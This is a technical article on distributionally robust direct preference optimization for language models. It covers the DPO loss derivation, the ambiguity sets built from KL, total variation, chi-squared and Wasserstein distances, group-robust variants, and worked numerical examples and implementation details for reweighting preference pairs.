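# Distributionally robust direct preference optimization

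## Direct preference optimization and the worst-case version of its loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model to the judgments, then trains the language model to earn high reward. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgments, with a loss much like that of logistic regression. Like most supervised learning, it minimizes the average loss over a training set, which makes sense only if later users and prompts resemble the ones in that set. Distributionally robust variants of DPO relax this assumption. They minimize the largest average loss over a set of data distributions close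 to the training data, so the model should perform well if the data it meets in deployment resembles any of them.

### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a label that records which response a judge preferred. We write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other. The judge is often a paid annotator, but researchers also use reward models and other language models.

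Learning from such labels takes some model of how judges choose. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. A response is preferred with probability 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when its reward is higher by 2. Labels are therefore random even when all judges share the same rewards, and a response whose reward is lower by 2 still wins 12% of its comparisons. The model also uses a single reward function for everyone, although real populations do not share one.

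RLHF takes the fitted reward and looks for a policy π, meaning a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, that solves

maximize over π: (average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The factor β weights this term, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

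This problem has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. For one prompt, the objective is the average under π of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β · average under π of log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible responses, and define

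π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

As a recipe this is useless, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could write. But the formula also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

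r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference log Z(x) cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio gap:

h = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]

DPO puts the policy in training in place of π_opt and fits it by maximum likelihood. Write M = βh for the margin, which is positive when the policy ranks the pair as labeled. The policy then implies a probability σ(M) for the recorded label, and the loss on the pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

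loss = −log σ(M) = log(1 + exp(−M))

Computing the loss for a preference pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and under the reference model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has loss log 2, or 0.693. β determines how far the policy must move from the reference to reach a given margin. For example, a margin of 3 requires a log-ratio gap of 30 at β = 0.1 but only 6 at β = 0.5.

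DPO matches RLHF exactly only if judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the data are sufficient to determine the rewards, and the model family contains π_opt. If any of these conditions fails, DPO is still usable as a classification loss on pairs, but its minimizer may not be the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective.

### Five pairs, one of them suspicious

Take a training set of five preference pairs at some point during training, with margins 3, 2, 1, 0 and −2.

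| Pair | Margin | Probability the policy gives the recorded label | Loss | Loss with the label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.127 |

The mean loss is 0.662, and the fifth pair supplies 64% of the total. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size σ(−M), which is one minus the probability in the third column, and the fifth pair accounts for nearly half of the sum of these sizes. Ordinary DPO therefore already concentrates on the pairs that the policy gets wrong, even without a robust loss.

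The last column follows from the form of the loss that Jian and Yang (2026) use for their own robust method in *TPO*. They write the label as +1 or −1 and multiply the margin by it, so reversing a label flips the sign of M. Since log(1 + exp(M)) − log(1 + exp(−M)) = M, the loss changes by exactly the margin. Reversing the fifth pair's label would reduce its loss from 2.127 to 0.127.

The loss on the fifth pair doesn't show whether its label should be reversed. The pair may be hard, meaning the annotator was right and the policy hasn't learned why yet (say, a correct but clumsy answer beside a fluent wrong one). Or it may be mislabeled, meaning the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one and the policy's ranking was right. The loss depends only on the margin and the label, so it is 2.127 in both cases. But more weight on the pair helps if it is hard and does damage if it is mislabeled.

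Both explanations are plausible. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, human annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 prompts, choosing the first, the second or a tie. They agreed with each other a little under 80% of the time. Some of the disagreement will be a tie against a narrow win, or a real difference in taste, so it doesn't show that 20% of the labels are wrong. But it is reason enough to have some doubt about a label that conflicts with a half-trained policy. Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), argue that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preference itself.

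### The worst case over nearby data

Even a training set with no wrong labels may misrepresent the people who later use the model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) notes that preferences vary by region, demographic group and language, and shift with social trends. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversation, and found that their preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. Who uses a model, and for what, also changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT*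 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, among users whose names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. These figures don't measure how much worse a DPO-trained model performs when its users change, but they make a perfect match between training and deployment seem unlikely.

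Let P̂ be the training distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each of n recorded pairs, and let D be some distance between distributions. Robust DPO solves

minimize over policies: maximum over all Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of the average of log(1 + exp(−M)) under Q

The distributions Q that satisfy the constraint form the ambiguity set, and ρ is its radius. With a suitable distance, ρ = 0 leaves only P̂ in the set and recovers ordinary DPO. The inner maximization comes after the choice of policy, so it evaluates each candidate policy on the distribution in the set where that policy's loss is highest. Doing well on one particular alternative is therefore not enough for a low worst-case loss. If deployment data follow a distribution in the set, the policy's average loss in deployment is at most the inner maximum.

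In the five-pair example, suppose Q gives the fifth pair a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each. The average loss then rises from 0.662 to 1.028. If the ambiguity set contains this Q, the robust loss of the current policy is at least 1.028, since another distribution in the set may give a higher loss.

The general method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), is much older than language models. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They describe DRO as a blend of stochastic programming, which optimizes for a single distribution, and robust optimization, which ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, often making it too cautious. Sets of distributions defined by a distance from observed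 data came into use much later, with work by Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013 among the first. These sets are appealing partly because their radius is adjustable and can shrink toward zero as data accumulate.

Xu and colleagues put DPO in this form in February 2025, using KL and Wasserstein distances. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) followed in March, using total variation and covering two-stage RLHF as well as DPO. Each group describes the other's work as concurrent. Wu and colleagues had applied DRO to DPO somewhat earlier with their method Dr. DPO, but they aimed it at unreliable pairs in the training data, whereas the two 2025 papers address a deployment distribution that differs from the training one. The formula is almost the same for both purposes, but they can conflict on pairs like the fifth, because guarding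 against a shift toward such pairs raises their weight, while guarding against bad labels ought to lower it.

### Four distances between distributions

The choice of distance D matters because, as Dong (2026) notes in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the kind of ambiguity set, and not only its radius, determines which shifts the method protects against. Most work on distributionally robust DPO uses one of four distances. For the first three, let pᵢ be the weight of pair i in the training data and qᵢ its weight under Q.

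The **KL divergence** of Q from P̂ is the sum of qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). It measures how strongly, on average, a draw from Q is evidence that it came from Q rather than P̂. Swapping Q and P̂ gives a different number and a different ambiguity set. The RLHF objective used the same divergence between two policies, as a penalty weighted by β, whereas here the divergence is between two data distributions and must be at most ρ.

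**Total variation** is half the sum of |qᵢ − pᵢ|. It is the share of probability one has to move to turn P̂ into Q. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P̂ and Q assign to the same event.

The **chi-squared divergence** is the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, or the average squared relative change in weight. Squaring makes one large change add more to the divergence than several small ones. Mandal and colleagues multiply the sum by ½ and Kuhn and colleagues do not, so a radius copied from one paper into another's code can be off by a factor of two.

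The Q above, which doubles the weight of the fifth pair, has a KL divergence of 0.105, a total variation of 0.2, and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 (0.125 with the factor of ½). Radii for different distances are not on a common scale, so a radius of 0.2 admits this Q under KL, only just admits it under total variation, and excludes it under chi-squared without the factor.

None of these three distances accounts for how similar two examples are. KL and chi-squared become infinite as soon as Q puts weight on a pair that is not in the dataset, so their balls around a finite dataset contain only reweightings of the recorded pairs. Total variation stays finite, so a strict total-variation ball also includes distributions with a small share of arbitrary new examples. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature uses a version restricted to the recorded data. The algorithm of Mandal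 and colleagues does so in practice, because it only computes new weights for the pairs in each minibatch.

The **Wasserstein distance** does take similarity into account. It starts from a ground metric d(z, z′), a chosen distance between two individual examples. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan states how much sand moves from each place to each other place, and its total is the sum of each amount multiplied by the distance it moves. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total among all plans that reshape one pile into the other. Suppose the ground metric puts a response and a close paraphrase 0.1 apart. Replacing the response with the paraphrase in one of the five pairs moves a fifth of the sand a distance of 0.1, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.02, while the KL divergence for the same change is infinite.

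Total variation is a special case. If every move between different examples costs 1, however alike they are, the optimal plan moves as little probability as possible, and its cost is the total variation distance. Jian and Yang use this cost for shifts between groups of users, arguing that the groups have no natural geometry.

The usual Wasserstein distance of order p raises the ground metric to the power p, averages it, and takes the p-th root of the result. Xu and colleagues omit the root, which matters when comparing radii. For p = 2, a radius of 0.01 in their notation is a radius of 0.1 in the standard one.

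## Naming the shift and checking that an ambiguity set contains it

The worst-case loss limits the loss in deployment only if the ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution. Checking this requires a guess about what will differ between training and deployment, and the guess is easier to state after splitting the data distribution into factors. Put the two responses in arbitrary order as y₁ and y₂, and let the label s be +1 if the judge preferred y₁ and −1 if the judge preferred y₂. Then

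P(x, y₁, y₂, s) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(s | x, y₁, y₂)

The first factor describes the prompts users send, the second the response pairs judges see for each prompt, and the third how judges choose between the responses. Xu and colleagues define their training distribution this way, with both responses drawn independently from the model before preference training and the label drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. Jian and Yang apply the same factorization to each group of users separately.

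### Shifts in each factor

New topics and languages change P(x). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyzed Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It found that the share of English prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Mathematics, coding and multi-turn conversations became more common.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses a million real queries to OpenAI models. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of prompts using MAUVE, a similarity score where values near 0 mean little overlap. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places. They then fine-tuned models on one period, user group or region and tested them on another, against otherwise identical models trained on data from the target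 setting. The models trained elsewhere lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between user groups. The 88% may be partly due to heavy users who send nearly the same prompt many times, since the winning model trained on prompts from the same group. The models were trained to imitate responses, so the results don't measure how much these shifts would hurt DPO.

P(y₁, y₂ | x) changes when a different model writes the responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls this response shift, a term that also covers the case where training updates the model that generates the responses. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) creates response shift in its experiments by adding two responses from a Mistral model to each recorded pair. Some response shift is almost unavoidable in DPO,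 because the trained policy's responses differ from those of the model that supplied its training pairs.

The third factor changes when judges with different preferences replace the original ones. One example is the age differences in model rankings that Petrova and colleagues found. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of them curated to express contrasting values. One contrast was between traditional and secular values, and another was between individual autonomy and economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country, so country is only a rough way to group judges by preference.

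Change over time is harder to measure, because models and questions change along with the judges. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, partly avoided this problem by using 1.26 million blind Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely altered the trend. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when votes were few, but showed no trend in 2024. These results are mildly reassuring about using old preference pairs for DPO, which learns from relative judgments, but they are a concern for anyone who builds pairs from old absolute ratings. Opposite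 changes on different prompts could still cancel out in the stronger model's share.

### What reweighting cannot reach

KL, chi-squared and restricted total-variation balls contain only reweightings of the recorded pairs. Reweighting can make a recorded prompt more or less common. It can change the distribution of response pairs for a prompt, P(y₁, y₂ | x), only if the data contain several response pairs for that prompt. It can change the distribution of preference labels for a response pair, P(s | x, y₁, y₂), only if judges disagreed on that pair.

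Most datasets offer little room for the last of these. Zhang and colleagues compare several and find that HH and PRISM, both widely used, have one annotator per prompt, while their own dataset has 2,582 prompts with at least ten. If seven of ten annotators chose y₁, reweighting can turn the 7–3 split into 3–7. But if only one annotator saw the pair, the opposite label has probability zero in the data, and no KL ambiguity set of finite radius can give it positive probability.

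For the five pairs in the previous section, reweighting can't raise the average loss above 2.127, the loss of the fifth pair, however large the radius. But if users came to reverse the recorded preference on the first pair, the loss on that pair would be 3.049.

The population distribution, from which the dataset is sampled, has no such gap, because Bradley-Terry with finite rewards always gives both labels positive probability. If 88% of judges prefer y₁ and 12% prefer y₂, an even split has a KL divergence of 0.43 from that distribution, which is large but finite. Xu and colleagues define their ambiguity sets around the population distribution and then replace it with the dataset, so the KL ball in their definition contains label shifts that are missing from the one in their algorithm.

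The difference matters less in a large dataset. If thousands of pairs resemble one another and 12% of their labels disagree with the majority, giving that 12% more weight has much the same effect as changing the judges. But this works only where dissenting labels exist, and some of those labels will be errors.

New prompts pose a similar problem. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) considers continuous data, where a divergence ball around a finite sample contains no continuous distribution until its radius reaches a threshold, beyond which it contains every distribution. The threshold for total variation is 1, its maximum, and the threshold for KL is infinite. Text is discrete, but people seldom repeat a long prompt word for word, so the deployment distribution will almost always lie outside a KL ball around the training set. The bound on deployment loss then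 doesn't strictly apply, and one has to argue instead that some reweighting of the dataset resembles deployment in the ways that affect the loss.

That argument is weakest when the dataset lacks whole kinds of response. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. They then trained models on sampled responses, using an automatic judge that always favored one chosen value. DPO and the other methods they tried barely moved the models toward that value. When the training responses instead came from prompting a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Reweighting the first kind of dataset could favor the few sets that contain a traditional response, but it couldn't supply one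 for the other prompts.

### What the ground metric has to price

A Wasserstein ball can contain distributions with new prompts, new responses and reversed labels, provided the ground metric assigns a finite distance to each of these changes. If reversing a label counts as a distance of 1 and the ball uses the order-1 Wasserstein distance, a radius of 0.1 allows up to 10% of the labels to be reversed. If the metric assigns an infinite distance to reversals, the ball allows none, whatever its radius.

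The choice of metric also determines which other shifts the ambiguity set contains. Suppose 30% of prompts are translated from English to Korean. If the metric compares meanings across languages and puts a prompt 0.3 from its translation, the set needs a radius of 0.09 to contain this shift. If the metric compares spelling and puts them 0.9 apart, the radius must be 0.27, and a ball that large also contains shifts that replace many English prompts with similarly spelled prompts about something else. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a neighboring field, makes the general point that the transport cost encodes domain knowledge about which cases are close. However, an example a finite distance from a real prompt may still be unrealistic. Jian and Yang perturb the numerical embedding of a prompt, and a point near that embedding need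 not correspond to any text.

### How large a radius a named shift needs

Suppose one group of users supplies 10% of the training pairs and will supply 50% of deployment traffic, while the pairs within each group keep their relative weights. For a share that goes from p to q, the KL divergence is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the KL divergence KL(q‖p) is 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.51. The total variation is |q − p| = 0.40, and the chi-squared divergence, without the factor of ½, is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)] = 1.78. Code that computes the KL divergence in the opposite direction would give 0.37.

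The same formulas apply to the measured shifts in English prompts and in ChatGPT use.

| Change in share | KL | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example group, 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.78 |
| English prompts on Chatbot Arena, about 80% to 50% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT messages unrelated to work, 53% to about 70% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| ChatGPT users with typically feminine names, 37% to 52% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

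These are minimum radii, since any change within the groups can only add to the divergence. They apply only if the training data have the earlier shares.

A ball large enough for the first row contains much more than that shift. The KL radius of 0.51 is log(5/3), which is also the divergence from deleting any 40% of the data and spreading its weight evenly over the rest. The ball also allows any tenth of the dataset, whether a group of users or a set of annotation mistakes, to receive half of the weight. In the five-pair example, the suspicious fifth pair could go from 20% of the weight to 67%. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a single pair could receive 40% of the weight under total variation, about 9% under KL and 1.3% under chi-squared. The inner maximization selects whichever distribution in the ball has the highest loss, regardless of the expected shift.

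KL makes the problem especially easy to see, because the divergence of the joint distribution is a sum over its factors:

KL for (x, y₁, y₂, s) = KL for prompts + average KL for response pairs + average KL for labels

(The averages are under Q.) A single radius therefore limits only the total shift, and the worst case can put all of it into any one factor. Someone who sets a population KL radius of 0.22 because English prompts may fall from 80% to 50% also guards against the case where the prompts stay the same and the judges change. On the pairs where 12% of judges preferred y₂, that share could rise to 38%. The policy then loses some accuracy on current preferences in exchange for protection against a change in judges that the person did not intend to cover.

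An old complaint about DRO is that an unrestricted worst case may just increase the weight of every misclassified point equally, leaving a degenerate solution. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) cites a 2018 result by Hu and colleagues for this. In a regression example in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), the worst case over inputs and outcomes together consists mostly of points with high loss due to noise. When only the distribution of inputs may change, the worst case is a region where the average loss is high. For preferences, allowing only the distribution of prompts to change would mean averaging over judges before looking for the worst prompts, so that one odd label couldn't make a prompt look difficult. In the analytical example in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024), a ball that ignores the structure of the shift has to grow with the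 shift to keep covering it, and the solution becomes overly cautious more and more often.

### Building the expected shift into the set

If the deployment shares are known, DRO is unnecessary. In the 10%-to-50% example, one can instead multiply the loss of each pair from the growing group by 5 and that of every other pair by 5/9. If one knows only that the share will lie between 10% and 50%, the worst case for any given policy is at one end of that interval, because the average loss is linear in the share.

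Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, handle the case where the groups are known and their future shares are not. (They abbreviate the method GRPO, which elsewhere usually means group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm.) Write L_g(π) for the average DPO loss on group g, with a description of the group added to each prompt. The objective is

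minimize over policies: maximum over groups g of L_g(π)

The largest group loss equals the maximum of Σ α_g L_g(π) over all nonnegative weights α that sum to 1, so the ambiguity set contains exactly the mixtures of the groups. In each training step, the algorithm draws a pair from group g, multiplies α_g by an exponential of the pair's loss, with a correction for group size, and rescales the weights. It then takes a gradient step on the pair, scaled by the new α_g. Groups with high cumulative loss therefore have more influence on training.

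The main test on a language model used opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. In each comparison, the preferred response was a country's most common answer and the other was a random alternative. On Gemma-2B, averaged over five runs, the robust method had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than the ordinary version. It gave more weight to the two countries on which the model initially did worst. This experiment used a squared loss instead of the DPO loss; the DPO version was tested in simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons. When the simulated groups differed only in size, weighting them by inverse size did almost as well as the robust method. When they were the same size but one was harder to learn, that weighting had no effect, but the robust method still helped. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant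 advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult, and that it can be overly conservative.

The conservatism comes from allowing every mixture, including one in which a group with 1% of the data gets all the weight. A group can also have the highest loss for reasons that training can't fix. If its judges answer at random, its expected loss can't fall below 0.693, and it may get most of the weight even though the model can't learn any preferences from its labels. Limiting how far the weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data would reduce both problems.

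TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, has such a limit. Its ambiguity set consists of distributions of the form

Q(x, y₁, y₂, s) = Σ ω_g · Q_g(x) · P_g(y₁, y₂ | x) · Q_g(s | x, y₁, y₂)

with the sum running over groups. One total-variation radius limits the distance of the group shares ω from the training shares. Each group also has a Wasserstein radius for its prompts and another for its labels, the latter applying separately to every prompt and response pair. The set is rectangular, meaning that each component can take any value within its own radius regardless of the others. One can therefore find the worst labels for each pair, then the worst prompts for each group, then the worst group shares. With a group radius of 0.40 and the others at zero, the set contains the 10%-to-50% shift. Mislabeled pairs gain weight only as part of their group, so if they are spread evenly over the groups, their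 total share stays the same.

This precision requires more decisions, namely choosing up to 2m + 1 radii for m groups and defining the groups themselves. In their experiments, Jian and Yang formed six groups by clustering prompt and response embeddings. This requires no demographic data, but the clusters may not match any real division among users. They also hold P_g(y₁, y₂ | x) fixed because an offline dataset contains fixed response pairs. In deployment, however, the trained policy writes its own responses, so TPO leaves out response shift, the one shift that DPO itself causes.

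In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train policies to win pairwise comparisons against an opponent policy. Their framework allows separate risk measures for prompts, response sampling, groups of annotators and opponents. Each measure gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and replacing it with an ordinary average removes that part of the protection. However, their main analysis covers only the opponent.

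Shifts over time have an obvious direction, which a symmetric ball does not account for. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to drifting preferences by discounting older pairs, and compares this with a sliding window that drops them. In a simulation with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, the discounted version beat ordinary DPO on preferences at step 101. Discounting helps if recent pairs resemble the future more than old ones do. It does not protect against a sudden change, and it wastes data if relative preferences are as stable as Chen and colleagues found them in 2024.

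*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes between balls around the training distribution, which suit minor shifts, and mixtures of groups, which suit changes in the proportions of known subpopulations. The following table extends this distinction to preference data.

| Expected shift | Factor that changes | Suitable set or remedy | Main requirement or risk |
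|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups change share, by known amounts | Group shares | Fixed weights, no worst case | Reliable forecast of the shares |
| Known groups change share, by unknown amounts | Group shares | Mixtures of groups, preferably within a total-variation radius of the training shares | Group labels; noisy groups can dominate |
| Recorded topics become more common, without group labels | Prompts | Small KL or chi-squared ball | Also raises the weight of mislabeled pairs |
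| New topics or languages | Prompts | Wasserstein ball over prompts | A metric that puts the new prompts near recorded ones |
| Responses from a newer model | Response pairs | Wasserstein ball over responses, or fresh pairs from that model | TPO and reweighting don't add responses |
| Kinds of response that the dataset lacks | Response pairs | New, deliberately varied responses | New annotation |
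| New judges who may reverse recorded preferences | Labels | Separate radius for labels | An estimate of how many labels would change |
| Gradual drift over time | Prompts, labels or both | Discount or drop old pairs | Dates on the pairs; drift that continues smoothly |

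## Reweighting existing pairs with a KL, total-variation or chi-squared ball

If the expected shift only changes how common the recorded prompts and responses are, and nobody has sorted them into groups, the ambiguity set needs to contain only reweightings of the dataset. The inner maximization is then over n nonnegative weights qᵢ, one per pair, that sum to 1. The worst case is the set of weights within the radius that maximizes Σ qᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the DPO loss on pair i. For KL, total variation and chi-squared, the solution is simple enough to compute at every training step.

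### The worst case in a KL ball

Let p be the training distribution, with weight 1/n on each pair, and take any number λ > 0. For weights inside the ball, ρ − KL(q‖p) is at least zero, so adding λ times this quantity can't lower the average loss:

Σ qᵢℓᵢ ≤ λρ + [Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λ · KL(q‖p)]

The bracket has the same form as the RLHF objective, with the loss in place of the reward and λ in place of β, and the same rearrangement solves it. Define

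wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ)

The bracket then equals λ log[mean of exp(ℓ/λ)] − λ · KL(q‖w), which is largest when q = w. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The lowest of these bounds is the dual form that Xu and colleagues use:

worst-case loss = infimum over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log[mean of exp(ℓ/λ)]

This replaces a search over n weights with a search over one number. The bound is also exact. As λ falls from infinity to zero, the weights w go from uniform to all on the pair with the highest loss, and their KL divergence from p rises continuously from 0 to log n (if no two pairs tie for the highest loss). For any ρ between these limits, some λ makes the divergence exactly ρ, and at that λ the two sides of the bound are equal. That λ is the temperature τ, and the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ).

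For the five pairs at τ = 1, exp(ℓ) is 1 + exp(−M), or 1.05, 1.14, 1.37, 2.00 and 8.39. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.08, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.60. The average loss is 1.42 under these weights, compared with 0.66 under equal weights, and the KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is 0.398. So τ = 1 solves the problem for a radius of about 0.40. At that radius, the dual expression is 1.42 for λ = 1, compared with 1.58 for λ = 0.5 and 1.63 for λ = 2.

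When ρ is small, the best λ is large, and expanding the logarithm turns the dual expression into roughly

mean loss + λρ + variance/(2λ)

This is smallest at λ = √(variance/(2ρ)), where it equals the mean loss plus √(2ρ · variance). A small KL ball therefore acts like a penalty on the standard deviation of the losses. The variance of the five losses is 0.586, so the approximation gives 1.35 at a radius of 0.40. The exact value is higher because the losses are skewed by one that is far above the rest.

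At the other extreme, putting all the weight on one pair has a KL divergence of log n, so once ρ reaches log n, the worst-case loss is the largest loss in the data. This threshold is 1.61 for five pairs and 9.21 for 10,000. The weights become very uneven well before that. With five pairs, τ = 0.5 implies a radius of 1.14 and puts 89% of the weight on the fifth pair.

### KLDPO, line by line

Xu and colleagues call their KL method KLDPO. Its inputs are the dataset, the reference policy, an initial policy, a learning rate and the temperature τ, but no radius. It repeats three steps until training converges:

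1. Compute the DPO loss on each pair, and give the pair a weight proportional to exp((ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/τ), where ℓ̄ is the mean loss.
2. Multiply each loss by its weight and add up the results.
3. Take a gradient step on the sum.

The mean ℓ̄ comes from the proof. In the exact solution, each weight is (1/n) · exp((ℓᵢ − c)/τ), where the constant c makes the weights sum to 1. Xu and colleagues show that c is at least ℓ̄ and then use ℓ̄ in its place, which makes the weights too large unless they are corrected. For the five pairs, the uncorrected weights sum to 1.44 at τ = 1 and to 4.19 at τ = 0.5, so the optimizer would take larger steps whenever the losses are spread out. Dividing the weights by their sum fixes this, and ℓ̄ then cancels because exp(−ℓ̄/τ) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The words "proportional to" in the first step imply this division, and Sahu and Wells (2026) state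 it explicitly in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. Their algorithm uses the same weights with a different loss, which fits the policy's log-probabilities to differences in reward.

Subtracting a constant is still useful for numerical reasons. At τ = 0.005, the smallest value Xu and colleagues report, even the starting loss of 0.693 gives exp(139), which overflows in 32-bit arithmetic. Subtracting the largest loss in the batch prevents the overflow.

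In training on several GPUs, each worker holds only a few pairs. Xu and colleagues found that averaging so few losses made the weights noisy, so they added an all-gather operation, which gives every worker all the losses, to average over the full batch. But noise in the mean has no effect if every worker subtracts the same mean and the weights are then normalized over the full batch. The explanation fits an implementation that skips the normalization or subtracts a different mean on each worker. Anyone reusing the code should check that the weights sum to 1 over the whole batch. Gathering is necessary in any case, because the normalizing sum includes every loss. If each worker held one pair and normalized separately, every weight would be 1 and KLDPO would be ordinary DPO.

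The gradient in the third step should treat the weights as constants. It is then the gradient of τ log[mean of exp(ℓ/τ)], the part of the dual expression that depends on the policy when τ is fixed. Automatic differentiation will also differentiate the weights unless the programmer prevents it. Doing so multiplies each pair's gradient by 1 + (ℓᵢ − L)/τ, where L is the weighted average loss. For the first three of the five pairs at τ = 1, this factor is −0.38, −0.30 and −0.11, so training would increase their losses.

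### Total variation and chi-squared

The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues draws a minibatch at each step, finds the worst-case weights within distance ρ of equal weights, and takes a gradient step with those weights held constant. They mainly use total variation and compute the weights with cvxpy, a general-purpose convex optimization library, but a solver isn't needed. Total variation limits how much weight can move, and each unit moved from one pair to another raises the average loss by the difference between their losses. The worst-case weights can therefore be found by adding ρ to the weight of the pair with the highest loss and removing ρ in total from the others, taking from the lowest losses first.

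At ρ = 0.2 the five weights become 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average loss is 1.08. In a batch of 64 pairs with the same ρ, the pair with the highest loss gets a weight of 0.216, about 14 times its original weight, while the pair with the second-highest loss gets no added weight, even if its loss is almost the same. If 1% of a dataset is mislabeled, 47% of batches of 64 contain at least one mislabeled pair, and a single one can take all the added weight. At ρ = 1, the largest value in the experiments, the policy learns from only one pair in each minibatch.

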